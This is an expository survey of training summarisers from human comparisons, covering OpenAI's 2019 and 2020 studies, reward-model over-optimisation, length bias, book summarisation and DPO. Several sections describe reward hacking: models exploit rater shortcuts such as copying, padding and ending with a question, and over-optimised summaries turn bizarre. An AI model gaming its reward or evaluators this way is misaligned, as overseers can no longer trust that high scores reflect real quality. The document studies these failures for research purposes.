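Training on human choices turned a model that seldom copied into one that copied almost all the time. It also roughly doubled copying in the version that had imitated summaries first, a much smaller increase.

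It isn't obvious why the gap is so large. The original GPT-2 copied about as rarely as the imitation-trained model on Reddit, and less often on news, so the gap didn't come from an initial tendency to copy. The KL penalty may be part of the reason. A model that has imitated thousands of summaries concentrates its probability on similar text, so switching to copying incurs a large penalty when measured from that model. The penalty is probably smaller when measured from the original GPT-2, which spreads its probability over many kinds of text.

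The researchers called the heavy copiers "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. The version trained only on human choices began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. When a post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay", or an article with a label such as "Winner:", those figures fell to 0.2% and 1.4%. The original GPT-2 almost never copied these openings either. So although the drop looks like a judgement about importance learned from raters, Ziegler and colleagues couldn't show that the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copied text.

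### Raters preferred copies to human summaries

To compare two systems, the team had three raters choose the better summary of each of 1,024 sources, with the majority deciding. The model trained only on human choices beat the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. It also beat the version that had first imitated summaries, on 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

Copying the first three sentences of the source, which requires no training, beat the model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. It also beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

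The version that raters preferred scored lower on ROUGE. Averaged over three variants of the metric, it scored 11.2 on Reddit and 28.7 on news, compared with 12.5 and 31.6 for the version trained by imitation first. This disagreement is unsurprising because ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, which these raters disliked, but it doesn't show whether ROUGE or the raters' judgment is more reliable.

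Some of the reference summaries were terrible, which makes the 96% less impressive. One Reddit user wrote several paragraphs about the singer Emma Blackery, whose music moved them almost to tears and made them jealous of her ability. Their own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model instead copied several sentences from near the start of the post, beginning with the writer's remark about being a musician. That is a poor opening, but a rater could reasonably prefer the copied text to a seven-word joke.

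The model's summaries and the references also differed in length. The program cut the model's summaries at a line break between 55 and 75 tokens, while the paper mentions no such rule for the references. People could therefore have preferred a model's summary because it was longer.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told raters to look for a useful summary that accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but their instructions didn't discourage copying. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and its copied summaries were accurate while most of the others were false. Raters chose the accurate ones, so the reward model learned to score copying highly and the summariser copied more.

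The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. With only 30 summaries per dataset the exact rates are rough, but 26 against 11 on Reddit and 29 against 20 on news are big differences. The versions that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false statements. If the models had produced more good paraphrases, raters might well have preferred them to copied passages. On this explanation, the models copied mainly because GPT-2's ability was limited, and the copying is weak evidence of what raters value in a summary beyond truth.

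But the reference summaries also lost heavily to copied text, even though the researchers said in their blog post that they found them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. So accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggested that raters also want to work fast, and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

In the article about the Harwick bridge, a rater can check a copy of the first sentence in a few seconds by finding the same words in the source. Checking the paraphrase "Cracks will shut the Harwick crossing until mid-April, and bus passengers face a longer trip" takes more work, because the rater has to work out when six weeks from Monday is and make sure that the detour affects the bus. The paraphrase might tell a commuter more of what they need, but a rater who is short of time could choose the copied sentence without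 forming any view about which facts matter.

The reference summaries may also have lost because raters didn't see the full articles. The team cut sources to 500 tokens, apparently for raters as well as for the model, and many news articles are longer than that. A reference summary based on the whole article could include facts from the missing part. Even a careful rater would think these facts were invented, and raters had been told to penalise invented information.

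### How far the raters and researchers agreed

The researchers themselves found the task hard. When two of them independently picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Some of the summaries were nearly equal in quality, and others had different faults, so one person might reject a summary for leaving out the main event while another might reject a different one for a grammatical mistake.

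How often the researchers agreed with the raters is less clear, because the paper gives two figures. For Reddit summaries, the main text gives 46%, but a table in the appendix gives 38% and lists 46% as the agreement between pairs of raters. The main text probably uses the wrong row of the table, since its figure for the cheerful-writing task also matches the one for pairs of raters.

If the table is right, raters agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the researchers. We would expect this if raters shared a shortcut, but the margin of error on the 38% is 5 points, so the evidence is weak. The check used only summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied, so it couldn't show how raters behaved later in training, when most of what they saw was copied.

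### Why high approval couldn't settle the question

The raters who judged the finished models came from the same pool as the raters who had trained them. Whether they wanted accurate summaries or rewarded copying because it was easy to check, the reward model would learn to favour copying and they would approve of the result. A score of 96% shows that training matched the raters' choices, which would be expected in either case.

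Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks in how people rate summaries. Rohin Shah was more positive at the time, and in the Alignment Newsletter he welcomed human evaluation as significantly more robust than any automated system. That is a fair point against relying on ROUGE, but asking more raters from the same pool doesn't help if they all use the same shortcut.

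A better test would ask raters to choose between a copied but unimportant sentence and an equally long, accurate paraphrase of the main point. Raters would pick the paraphrase if they wanted the important facts, or the copied sentence if they were checking for copying. The team didn't run this test. Its comparison of the first three sentences with the reference summaries comes closest, but those texts also differed in length and quality.

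In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters much more closely. The raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers found this reasonable when they looked into it. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly. The study didn't exactly repeat the 2019 experiment, but its results suggest that the two datasets need different explanations. News articles usually put the main facts at the top, so a preference for copied news may have been sensible, but the 97% vote for the first three sentences of Reddit posts looks much more like a shortcut.

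### Collecting choices during training

The team collected most of the raters' choices while the model was learning, so that the reward model could keep up as the summaries changed. The program kept sending new summaries to raters, with at least 1,000 questions waiting at any time, and paused training if answers fell behind schedule. It retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the choices collected so far.

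Raters preferred this version to one trained on 60,000 choices about the original GPT-2's summaries alone. The paper's results table shows it winning on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage is real, because training runs vary and repeating them with human raters is expensive. On Reddit, for example, raters preferred a model trained on 30,000 choices to the one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. For the simpler task of continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 choices were enough, and collecting them during training made no clear difference.

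Collecting choices during training also made poor ratings harder to catch. Answers typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, and some of a poor rater's answers might already have been used to train the reward model by the time the system identified that rater. Scale AI checked its raters by mixing in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, but the summaries in these questions came from the original GPT-2. As the model moved towards copying, it became possible to tell the test questions from the real ones.

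Once the model was mostly copying, the comparisons became less informative. A rater who sees four copied passages can pick the best one but can't choose a good paraphrase over it. Later comparisons could then help the model choose which sentences to copy, but they could do little to stop it from copying.

OpenAI's researchers did not necessarily look at the output during training. In one run of the story task, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still produced fluent English, but training now pushed it toward the lowest ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run.

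The team also proposed collecting raters' choices in batches. Raters would judge a large set of summaries, and the team would train a reward model on their answers and hold it fixed while training the summariser. The cycle would then start again with summaries from the new summariser. This would keep the reward model reasonably up to date and leave time to check the raters' work between rounds. Another idea was to ask raters to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction, because two people who disagree about which of two faults is worse may still agree that both are real.

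The next study adopted the batches and started preference training from a model that had already learned to imitate reference summaries. In a blog post about that study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI wrote that the 2019 raters had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time the researchers trained the raters more closely, monitored how often the raters agreed with them, and paid by the hour, which removed one reason to hurry.

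## The 2020 OpenAI summariser trained on Reddit posts

After OpenAI's 2019 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues supervised the raters more closely and replaced GPT-2 with larger GPT-3-style models, which had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models only on Reddit posts, because a news summary that copies the start of the article is very hard to beat. They published their comparisons, and researchers still use the task to study how training on human choices goes wrong, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) does.

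### The posts and their authors' summaries

The team started from about 3 million posts, each with a summary by its author. It removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens and posts from forums that a general reader couldn't follow, which left 287,790 posts. For imitation training, it kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, because shorter summaries were often poor and a narrow range of lengths limits how much length can affect a comparison.

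These references have an unusual advantage as evidence of what people find important, because their writers know why they posted. But the writers weren't asked to be careful, and many were not. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, so a model trained on them learns mostly what matters when someone asks strangers for advice about a partner.

### What the raters looked for

The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence meant "is the summary a good representation of the post?", and purpose meant that a summary of a request for advice should still read as a request for advice. The instructions set no fixed weights, and raters learned the trade-offs from practice and from the researchers' feedback. The paper defines the goal as summaries that are good "according to our judgments".

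The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. This gives raters more guidance than Zopf's question about which sentence was more important, but the imagined reader is still generic, with no task and no prior knowledge.

Raters who have read a post find it hard to judge a summary on behalf of someone who hasn't, because they fill in whatever the summary leaves unclear. So the raters first read the summaries without the posts and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. For example, anyone who has read the Harwick article can tell that the summary "Cracks in two supports, 41 takes 20 minutes longer from Monday" is about a closed bridge and a bus. A rater who hasn't read it might write "something is wrong with a building, and a journey is slower". When the rater then reads the article, they can use that note to see what the summary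 failed to convey. The procedure probably also counted against copied fragments that make sense only in context.

The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

### From choices to a summariser

The team collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, retraining the reward model after each batch on all the comparisons so far. More than 40% of the comparisons included the reference summary. The rest were between two model-written summaries, some of which came from summarisers trained using earlier reward models.

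Each reward model began as a copy of the imitating model, with a new output that gives a single number as the score. The team shifted the scores so that reference summaries averaged zero. Since differences between scores are log odds, people should prefer a summary with a score of 1 to a reference with a score of 0 at odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Reinforcement learning needs posts but no reference summaries, so it could use the larger set of 287,790 posts. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05 and measured how far the trained model had moved from the imitating model. By the end of training, the 6.7-billion model's KL divergence from the imitating model was 14. Over a 40-token summary, that is 0.35 per token, so the trained model typically gave each token it wrote about 1.4 times the probability that the imitating model did. Over the whole summary, this multiplies to a factor of more than a million,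 but the penalty was only 0.05 × 14, or 0.7 points of reward.

### Winning against the references

Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, and 43% for a model ten times as large as the 1.3-billion one but trained only by imitation.

The trained models also wrote longer summaries, usually near the top of the permitted range. To control for this, the team fitted a model of the raters' choices with a quality score *q* for each summariser and a term for length:

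$$\log \text{odds}(i \text{ beats } j) = q_i - q_j + c \,\log\frac{\text{length}_i}{\text{length}_j}.$$

Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the difference in quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the references falls from about 70% to about 65% (from 0.85 to 0.62 in log odds). Length explained about a third of this model's lead over the imitation-only model of the same size.

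This correction is useful, but it can remove judgements about importance along with any preference for length itself, because raters may choose a longer summary for an extra fact it contains. The 65% is best read as an estimate of how often raters would prefer the model's summary if both summaries were the same length.

The team also tried the models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and raters scored the results from 1 to 7:

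| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, comparisons on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, imitation on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained on Reddit comparisons nearly matched one trained on news references, with summaries little more than half as long. It must have learned something that isn't specific to relationship advice. But quality also rises with length all the way down the table, and the same problem affects the reward model. On pairs of news summaries it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another. Simply picking the longer summary agreed with them 62.4% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the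 smaller reward model's figure, but the table in its appendix has 64.8% there and 62.4% for length.)

### What the reward model had learned

To find out what the reward model responded to, Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Other raters, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. In 97.2% of cases, the model also scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped. Counting words could not distinguish those two versions, so the model had learned a good deal about who did what.

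The reward model did much worse when the improvement made the summary shorter. People preferred those edits 76.4% of the time, and the reward model only 62.6%. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%. It also reports that the model matched people almost exactly on edits that made the summary longer (89.2% against 88.6%). So the model could detect improvements, but it scored them too low when they came from cutting text.

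The raters only slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts. In pairs written by the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, they chose the longer summary 55.8% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 59.8% of the time.

In another test, the team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time. Most of its training posts asked for advice, so it had apparently learned a different shortcut, which was to favour summaries that end with a question. The larger model correctly preferred the original summary 74.5% of the time, but it was worse than the smaller one at rejecting a summary that was just the post's title repeated twice.

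### Optimising the reward too far

A reward model with flaws like these may still score ordinary summaries well. To see how far such a model could be trusted, the team trained a series of summarisers against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Cutting the penalty's weight from 0.10 to 0.05, for instance, raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Raters then compared each summariser's output with the reference summaries.

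At first the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell. Eventually, raters liked the summaries less the higher the reward model scored them.

At the far end of the curve, at a KL divergence of about 250, the summaries are bizarre. One Reddit user's fridge had been broken for a month and the landlord hadn't fixed it. The summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends by begging for help. Much the same "compromise offer" wording appears in summaries about a roommate's rent and a colleague who watches Netflix all day. As the researchers point out, the rough gist survives, but the accuracy and the English hold up less well.

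ROUGE has the same weakness. When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when it kept the one with the highest reward.

### Predicting the peak

Mapping this curve with human raters is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced them with a large "gold" reward model (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022; this is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not Yang Gao of APRIL). The gold model labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then tracked the gold model's score as they optimised against the smaller models.

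Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score follows

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(a - b \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

Best-of-*n* means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gain peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at a divergence of 16, but reaching that would require picking the best of about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, so it can more easily go past the peak.

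Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also point out that a learned preference for length can continue past the point where extra length stops helping.

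In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. In their experiments, which again used a large model in place of raters, the peak grew very slowly, roughly with √log *M*. If that formula is right, doubling OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would raise the peak by about 3%. A plain logarithm fitted the results nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a summariser can safely use grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

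Experiments with simulated raters can measure how far a reward model departs from the labels, but they can't show whether the labels reflect what people find important. If real raters choose a summary because it merely looks thorough, that choice counts as correct in these experiments.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to average several reward models, since an error in one may not appear in the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). As judged by a larger reward model, summaries selected by best-of-*n* with a single reward model beat the imitating model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models raised this to 90%, but the full benefit required models from separate pretraining runs.

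After reinforcement learning, however, the summaries were twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post had also doubled. The summaries raters preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected, and their preference for copying was also slight. All five reward models had learned these same slight preferences, so averaging the models couldn't prevent the summariser from exaggerating the preferences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging more reward models cancels more of their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

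Collecting fresh comparisons instead keeps the reward model up to date, as in 2019. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains got smaller after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives they tried, which supports OpenAI's choice to do the same in 2020.

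New comparisons cost money, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses the old ones with different weights. The weight of a comparison between summaries *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> is

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

If the summariser has become three times as likely to write one of the summaries and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets six times the weight. This trains the reward model more on summaries like those the summariser now produces. On the Reddit task, this method beat standard training without any new human comparisons. However, weighting cannot recover judgements about kinds of summary that hardly appear in the old comparisons.

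Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. Correcting for length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

Length bias has generally proved hard to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections often go too far and hurt performance. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting only for length can push the model towards other features that tend to win comparisons, such as flattery and a confident tone.

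It is also getting harder to notice, because many studies now use language models as judges instead of human raters, and a judge that favours longer summaries could easily approve of a summariser that has learned to pad. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%.

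### Does better coverage mean better judgement of importance?

Besides choosing between summaries, OpenAI's raters scored some of them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summarisers trained on comparisons beat the imitation-only ones on all four, most of all on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the imitation-only model.

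The coverage scores are the study's best evidence that the comparisons taught the model something about salience. Raters were told to give a high coverage score when a summary has the main information a reader needs to understand the situation, which is close to a definition of salience for that reader. In one sample from the paper, an 18-year-old has been on a few dates with a girl and can't tell whether she sees it as a relationship. The imitation-only model repeated the post's title and scored 2 for coverage. The model trained on comparisons mentioned the dates, the worry and the question of whether to ask her, and scored 7.

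Another sample is less convincing. A woman forgot to give her boss the schedule from her other job, so she got no shifts that week. The imitation-only model's summary included the forgotten schedule, the consequence and her request for advice, but it misstated the consequence as being scheduled for the wrong week, and it scored 3 for coverage. The other model's summary included nearly the same facts, stated the consequence correctly, added that she wanted to redeem herself, and scored 6. Much of that gain seems to reflect accuracy, which was scored separately.

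Length is a bigger problem because the team corrected its win rates for length but not these coverage scores. A 45-token summary can include more than a 30-token one without reflecting a better sense of what matters. Under the rubric, a summary should also match the post's purpose, such as seeking advice. Habitually ending with a question would help a model meet this criterion on most of these posts, whether or not it had understood what the author wanted to know.

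The advantage that remained at equal length, the swapped-role test and the transfer to news make it unlikely that padding explains the whole gain. The model seems to have learned to include more of what these raters, who were trained to share the researchers' standards, considered essential. It is much less clear how the model ranked one fact against another, because coverage and the reward are each a single score for the whole summary. Giving raters two accurate summaries of equal length that differ in a single fact would test this directly. Later analyses of the same comparisons try to infer such preferences from the raters' choices.

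### No equal spending on reference summaries

The headline result also leaves out an important comparison. The imitation-only models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the models trained on comparisons also used thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised work by raters. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have included a model trained to imitate high-quality reference summaries collected with similar effort, but they decided this was too expensive.

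The 61% against 43% result therefore shows that careful comparisons improve on casual references, but not that comparing summaries was a better use of the raters' time than writing them. If a careful summary of a Reddit post takes ten minutes, the raters could have written 18,000 in 3,000 hours.

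## Dividing effort between written examples and comparisons

OpenAI ran a fairer test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the same trained raters both wrote and compared summaries, so the researchers could estimate how useful an hour of each task was.

How many written examples and comparisons to collect depends on what imitating the examples contributes. Imitation can enter preference training in three places. It produces the starting model, which has to write passable summaries before comparing them is useful. The KL penalty then keeps the trained model close to that starting model. Some methods also add the imitation loss to the loss on comparisons, as an extra likelihood term.

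### Summarising a book in layers

Wu and colleagues' raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and another hour to write a summary. Few projects could collect thousands of summaries this way. The team therefore split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens, and a program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries. The same model writes every summary, and its input includes earlier summaries from the same round, which give a rough account of what has happened so far.

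For these small tasks, the raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used reinforcement learning, much as it had for Reddit posts.

After each round, the team went back to the latest imitation-trained model as both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty. They didn't continue from the best model so far because reinforcement learning narrowed the range of outputs in unhelpful ways. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects".

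Raters judged how good each summary was for its length. Length then had an insignificant effect on their ratings, which removes one of the main doubts about the Reddit results.

For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored the summaries. The largest model trained on comparisons clearly beat an imitation-only model of the same size. More than 5% of the comparison-trained model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were much worse than human ones.

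### What an hour of each kind of work buys

The model trained on comparisons had also learned from far more data, so Wu and colleagues ran a separate test with smaller models on passages from the beginnings of books. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 written summaries.

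Comparisons were also quicker. A rater needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a single comparison took 4 minutes and a written summary took 6.5, so comparing was modestly faster. Most of the gain came from having raters compare three summaries of the same passage in pairs, which spread the reading time over three comparisons and reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

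At those rates, 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,380 hours, and 20,000 written summaries take about 2,170. The data for the better model also took about a third less time to produce.

Comparisons became more valuable once the model had imitated enough examples to be competent, probably because they are between summaries the model itself writes, so they can correct the mistakes it makes. This is a little surprising, because a comparison provides at most one bit of information and a written summary could provide thousands. But many of those bits are about wording, which a large language model already handles well.

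### What a rater cannot see in one passage

Summarizing books in layers makes it practical to collect feedback on them, but it also limits what raters can know about importance, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. That text was either one passage or a set of lower-level summaries.

In a mystery novel, a detail in the second chapter may matter only in the last one. A rater who sees just that passage could reasonably prefer a summary that omits the detail. Later layers can't restore it, and a rater who judges those layers can't tell that it is missing. Wu and colleagues give a related example, in which small signs of love or resentment are scattered through a book. Each may be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme.

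Missing context can cause factual errors too. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

Collecting more written summaries wouldn't solve this, since a person who summarizes one passage doesn't know how the book ends either. Feedback on the higher layers didn't help much. Models trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as models trained on every layer, possibly because raters agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries.

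### Splitting a fixed budget

Wu and colleagues tried only a few mixtures of written examples and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested such mixtures much more widely in *Balancing the Budget*, with over 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following detailed instructions and solving school maths problems.

Each run used between 100 and 20,000 examples. The researchers made 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of these written examples for imitation, and the rest comparisons. They started from general language models of up to 8 billion parameters and used DPO to train on the comparisons. For summarisation, the written examples were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and the comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 dataset.

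With fewer than 1,000 examples, imitation alone did best. With larger budgets, results generally improved as the share of comparisons rose, as long as some imitation remained. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% imitation did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. The table shows what those budgets contain and how long they would take at the rates Wu and colleagues measured for book passages, which are about as long as the longer Reddit posts.

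| Budget | Written examples | Comparisons | Rater time at book-passage rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 25% imitation | 1,250 | 3,750 | about 250 hours |
| 20,000 examples, 75% imitation | 15,000 | 5,000 | about 1,780 hours |

The larger budget has more of both kinds of data, so its extra 13,750 written examples and 1,250 comparisons bought almost nothing.

For summarisation, part of the explanation may be that, as in 2020, the reference summaries were written casually while the comparisons were made carefully. The measure of success also puts imitation at a disadvantage, because Raghavendra and colleagues counted how often a model's summary beat the reference summary, and a model that imitated the references perfectly would win only half the time. But neither point explains the similar result for maths, where the written solutions had correct answers and the score was the share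 of problems solved.

GPT-4o judged which summary better covered "the most important points" without unimportant details. This question addresses salience more directly than asking which summary is better. But the answers reflect one language model's judgments of importance, and the instructions included a worked example in which the more concise summary wins.

### Why some imitation has to come first

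Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on comparisons alone. The smaller models barely improved on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising but made only modest progress in maths.

On maths problems, the starting model often answered with a single number, although its instructions asked for numbered steps. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote longer but rambling answers. Asked for the price of a pair of boots, one such model repeated the same meaningless sum, 38 + 0, line after line without reaching an answer. When the researchers used 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for imitation instead, the model learned the format and solved many more problems.

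Comparisons can make one existing kind of answer more likely than another, but they are poor at teaching a kind that the model almost never gives. This is less of a problem for summarising, because general language models have already seen many Reddit posts that end in a short summary. Accordingly, the benefit of a little imitation was more gradual on the tasks the study calls "stylistic", which include summarisation. Imitation can still matter in other ways. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, for example, the model that began by imitating summaries copied far less.

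The study's price estimates also favour comparisons, though less strongly than OpenAI's timings. It cites $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison, whereas OpenAI's raters took 3.6 times as long to write a summary as to make a comparison. For maths and instruction following, the researchers simulated a range of prices, from a written example costing ten times as much as a comparison to a comparison costing five times as much as a written example. Buying written examples beyond the initial amount was worthwhile only if the budget was small or writing was much cheaper than comparing.

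Reddit users write summaries without being paid. Someone who already has many of these free summaries has little reason not to use them for the starting model, but paying for thousands more of the same quality would be hard to justify.

### Training directly on comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues' results depend partly on how DPO uses the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the same objective that OpenAI had used, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty:

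$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \quad \text{averaged over the new model's summaries.}$$

At the best possible solution, moving a little probability from one summary to another can't improve the average. That requires the expression above to have the same value for every summary of a given source. Call this value *c*(*x*) and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

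So we can infer the reward from how much more likely the ideal model is than the starting model to write each summary. Suppose β is 0.1 and a summary with the Harwick closing date has a reward 0.2 higher than one about the bus. The odds of writing the summary with the date rather than the one about the bus should then grow by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If the starting model was twice as likely to write the bus summary, the ideal model is 3.7 times as likely to write the one with the date.

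The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so *c*(*x*) cancels. Substituting the expression for the reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

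This formula contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, so training needs just the comparisons and a starting model. The KL penalty still applies because the formula includes the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the Reddit posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning with a reward model. Training a model only to imitate the summaries that raters had chosen didn't improve significantly on the starting model, which suggests that much of a comparison's value comes from the rejected summary.

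*Direct Preference Optimization* compares GPT-4's judgments of summaries with people's, and its results show that the wording of the question can change which method GPT-4 favours. When asked only which summary better captured the important information, GPT-4 preferred DPO to reinforcement learning 47% of the time. When the question also mentioned concision, it preferred DPO 54% of the time, even though the summaries were the same. People preferred DPO 58% of the time.

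### When the chosen summary becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries, so it can fall while both summaries become less likely. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and training lowers these to −45 and −67. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ rises from 0 to 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen summary.

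Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out when this happens. Let *g<sub>c</sub>* be the gradient of the chosen text's log-probability, meaning the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise it fastest, and let *g<sub>r</sub>* be the same for the rejected text. One small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction *g<sub>c</sub>* − *g<sub>r</sub>*, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

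$$\text{chosen: } \lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r \rVert^2.$$

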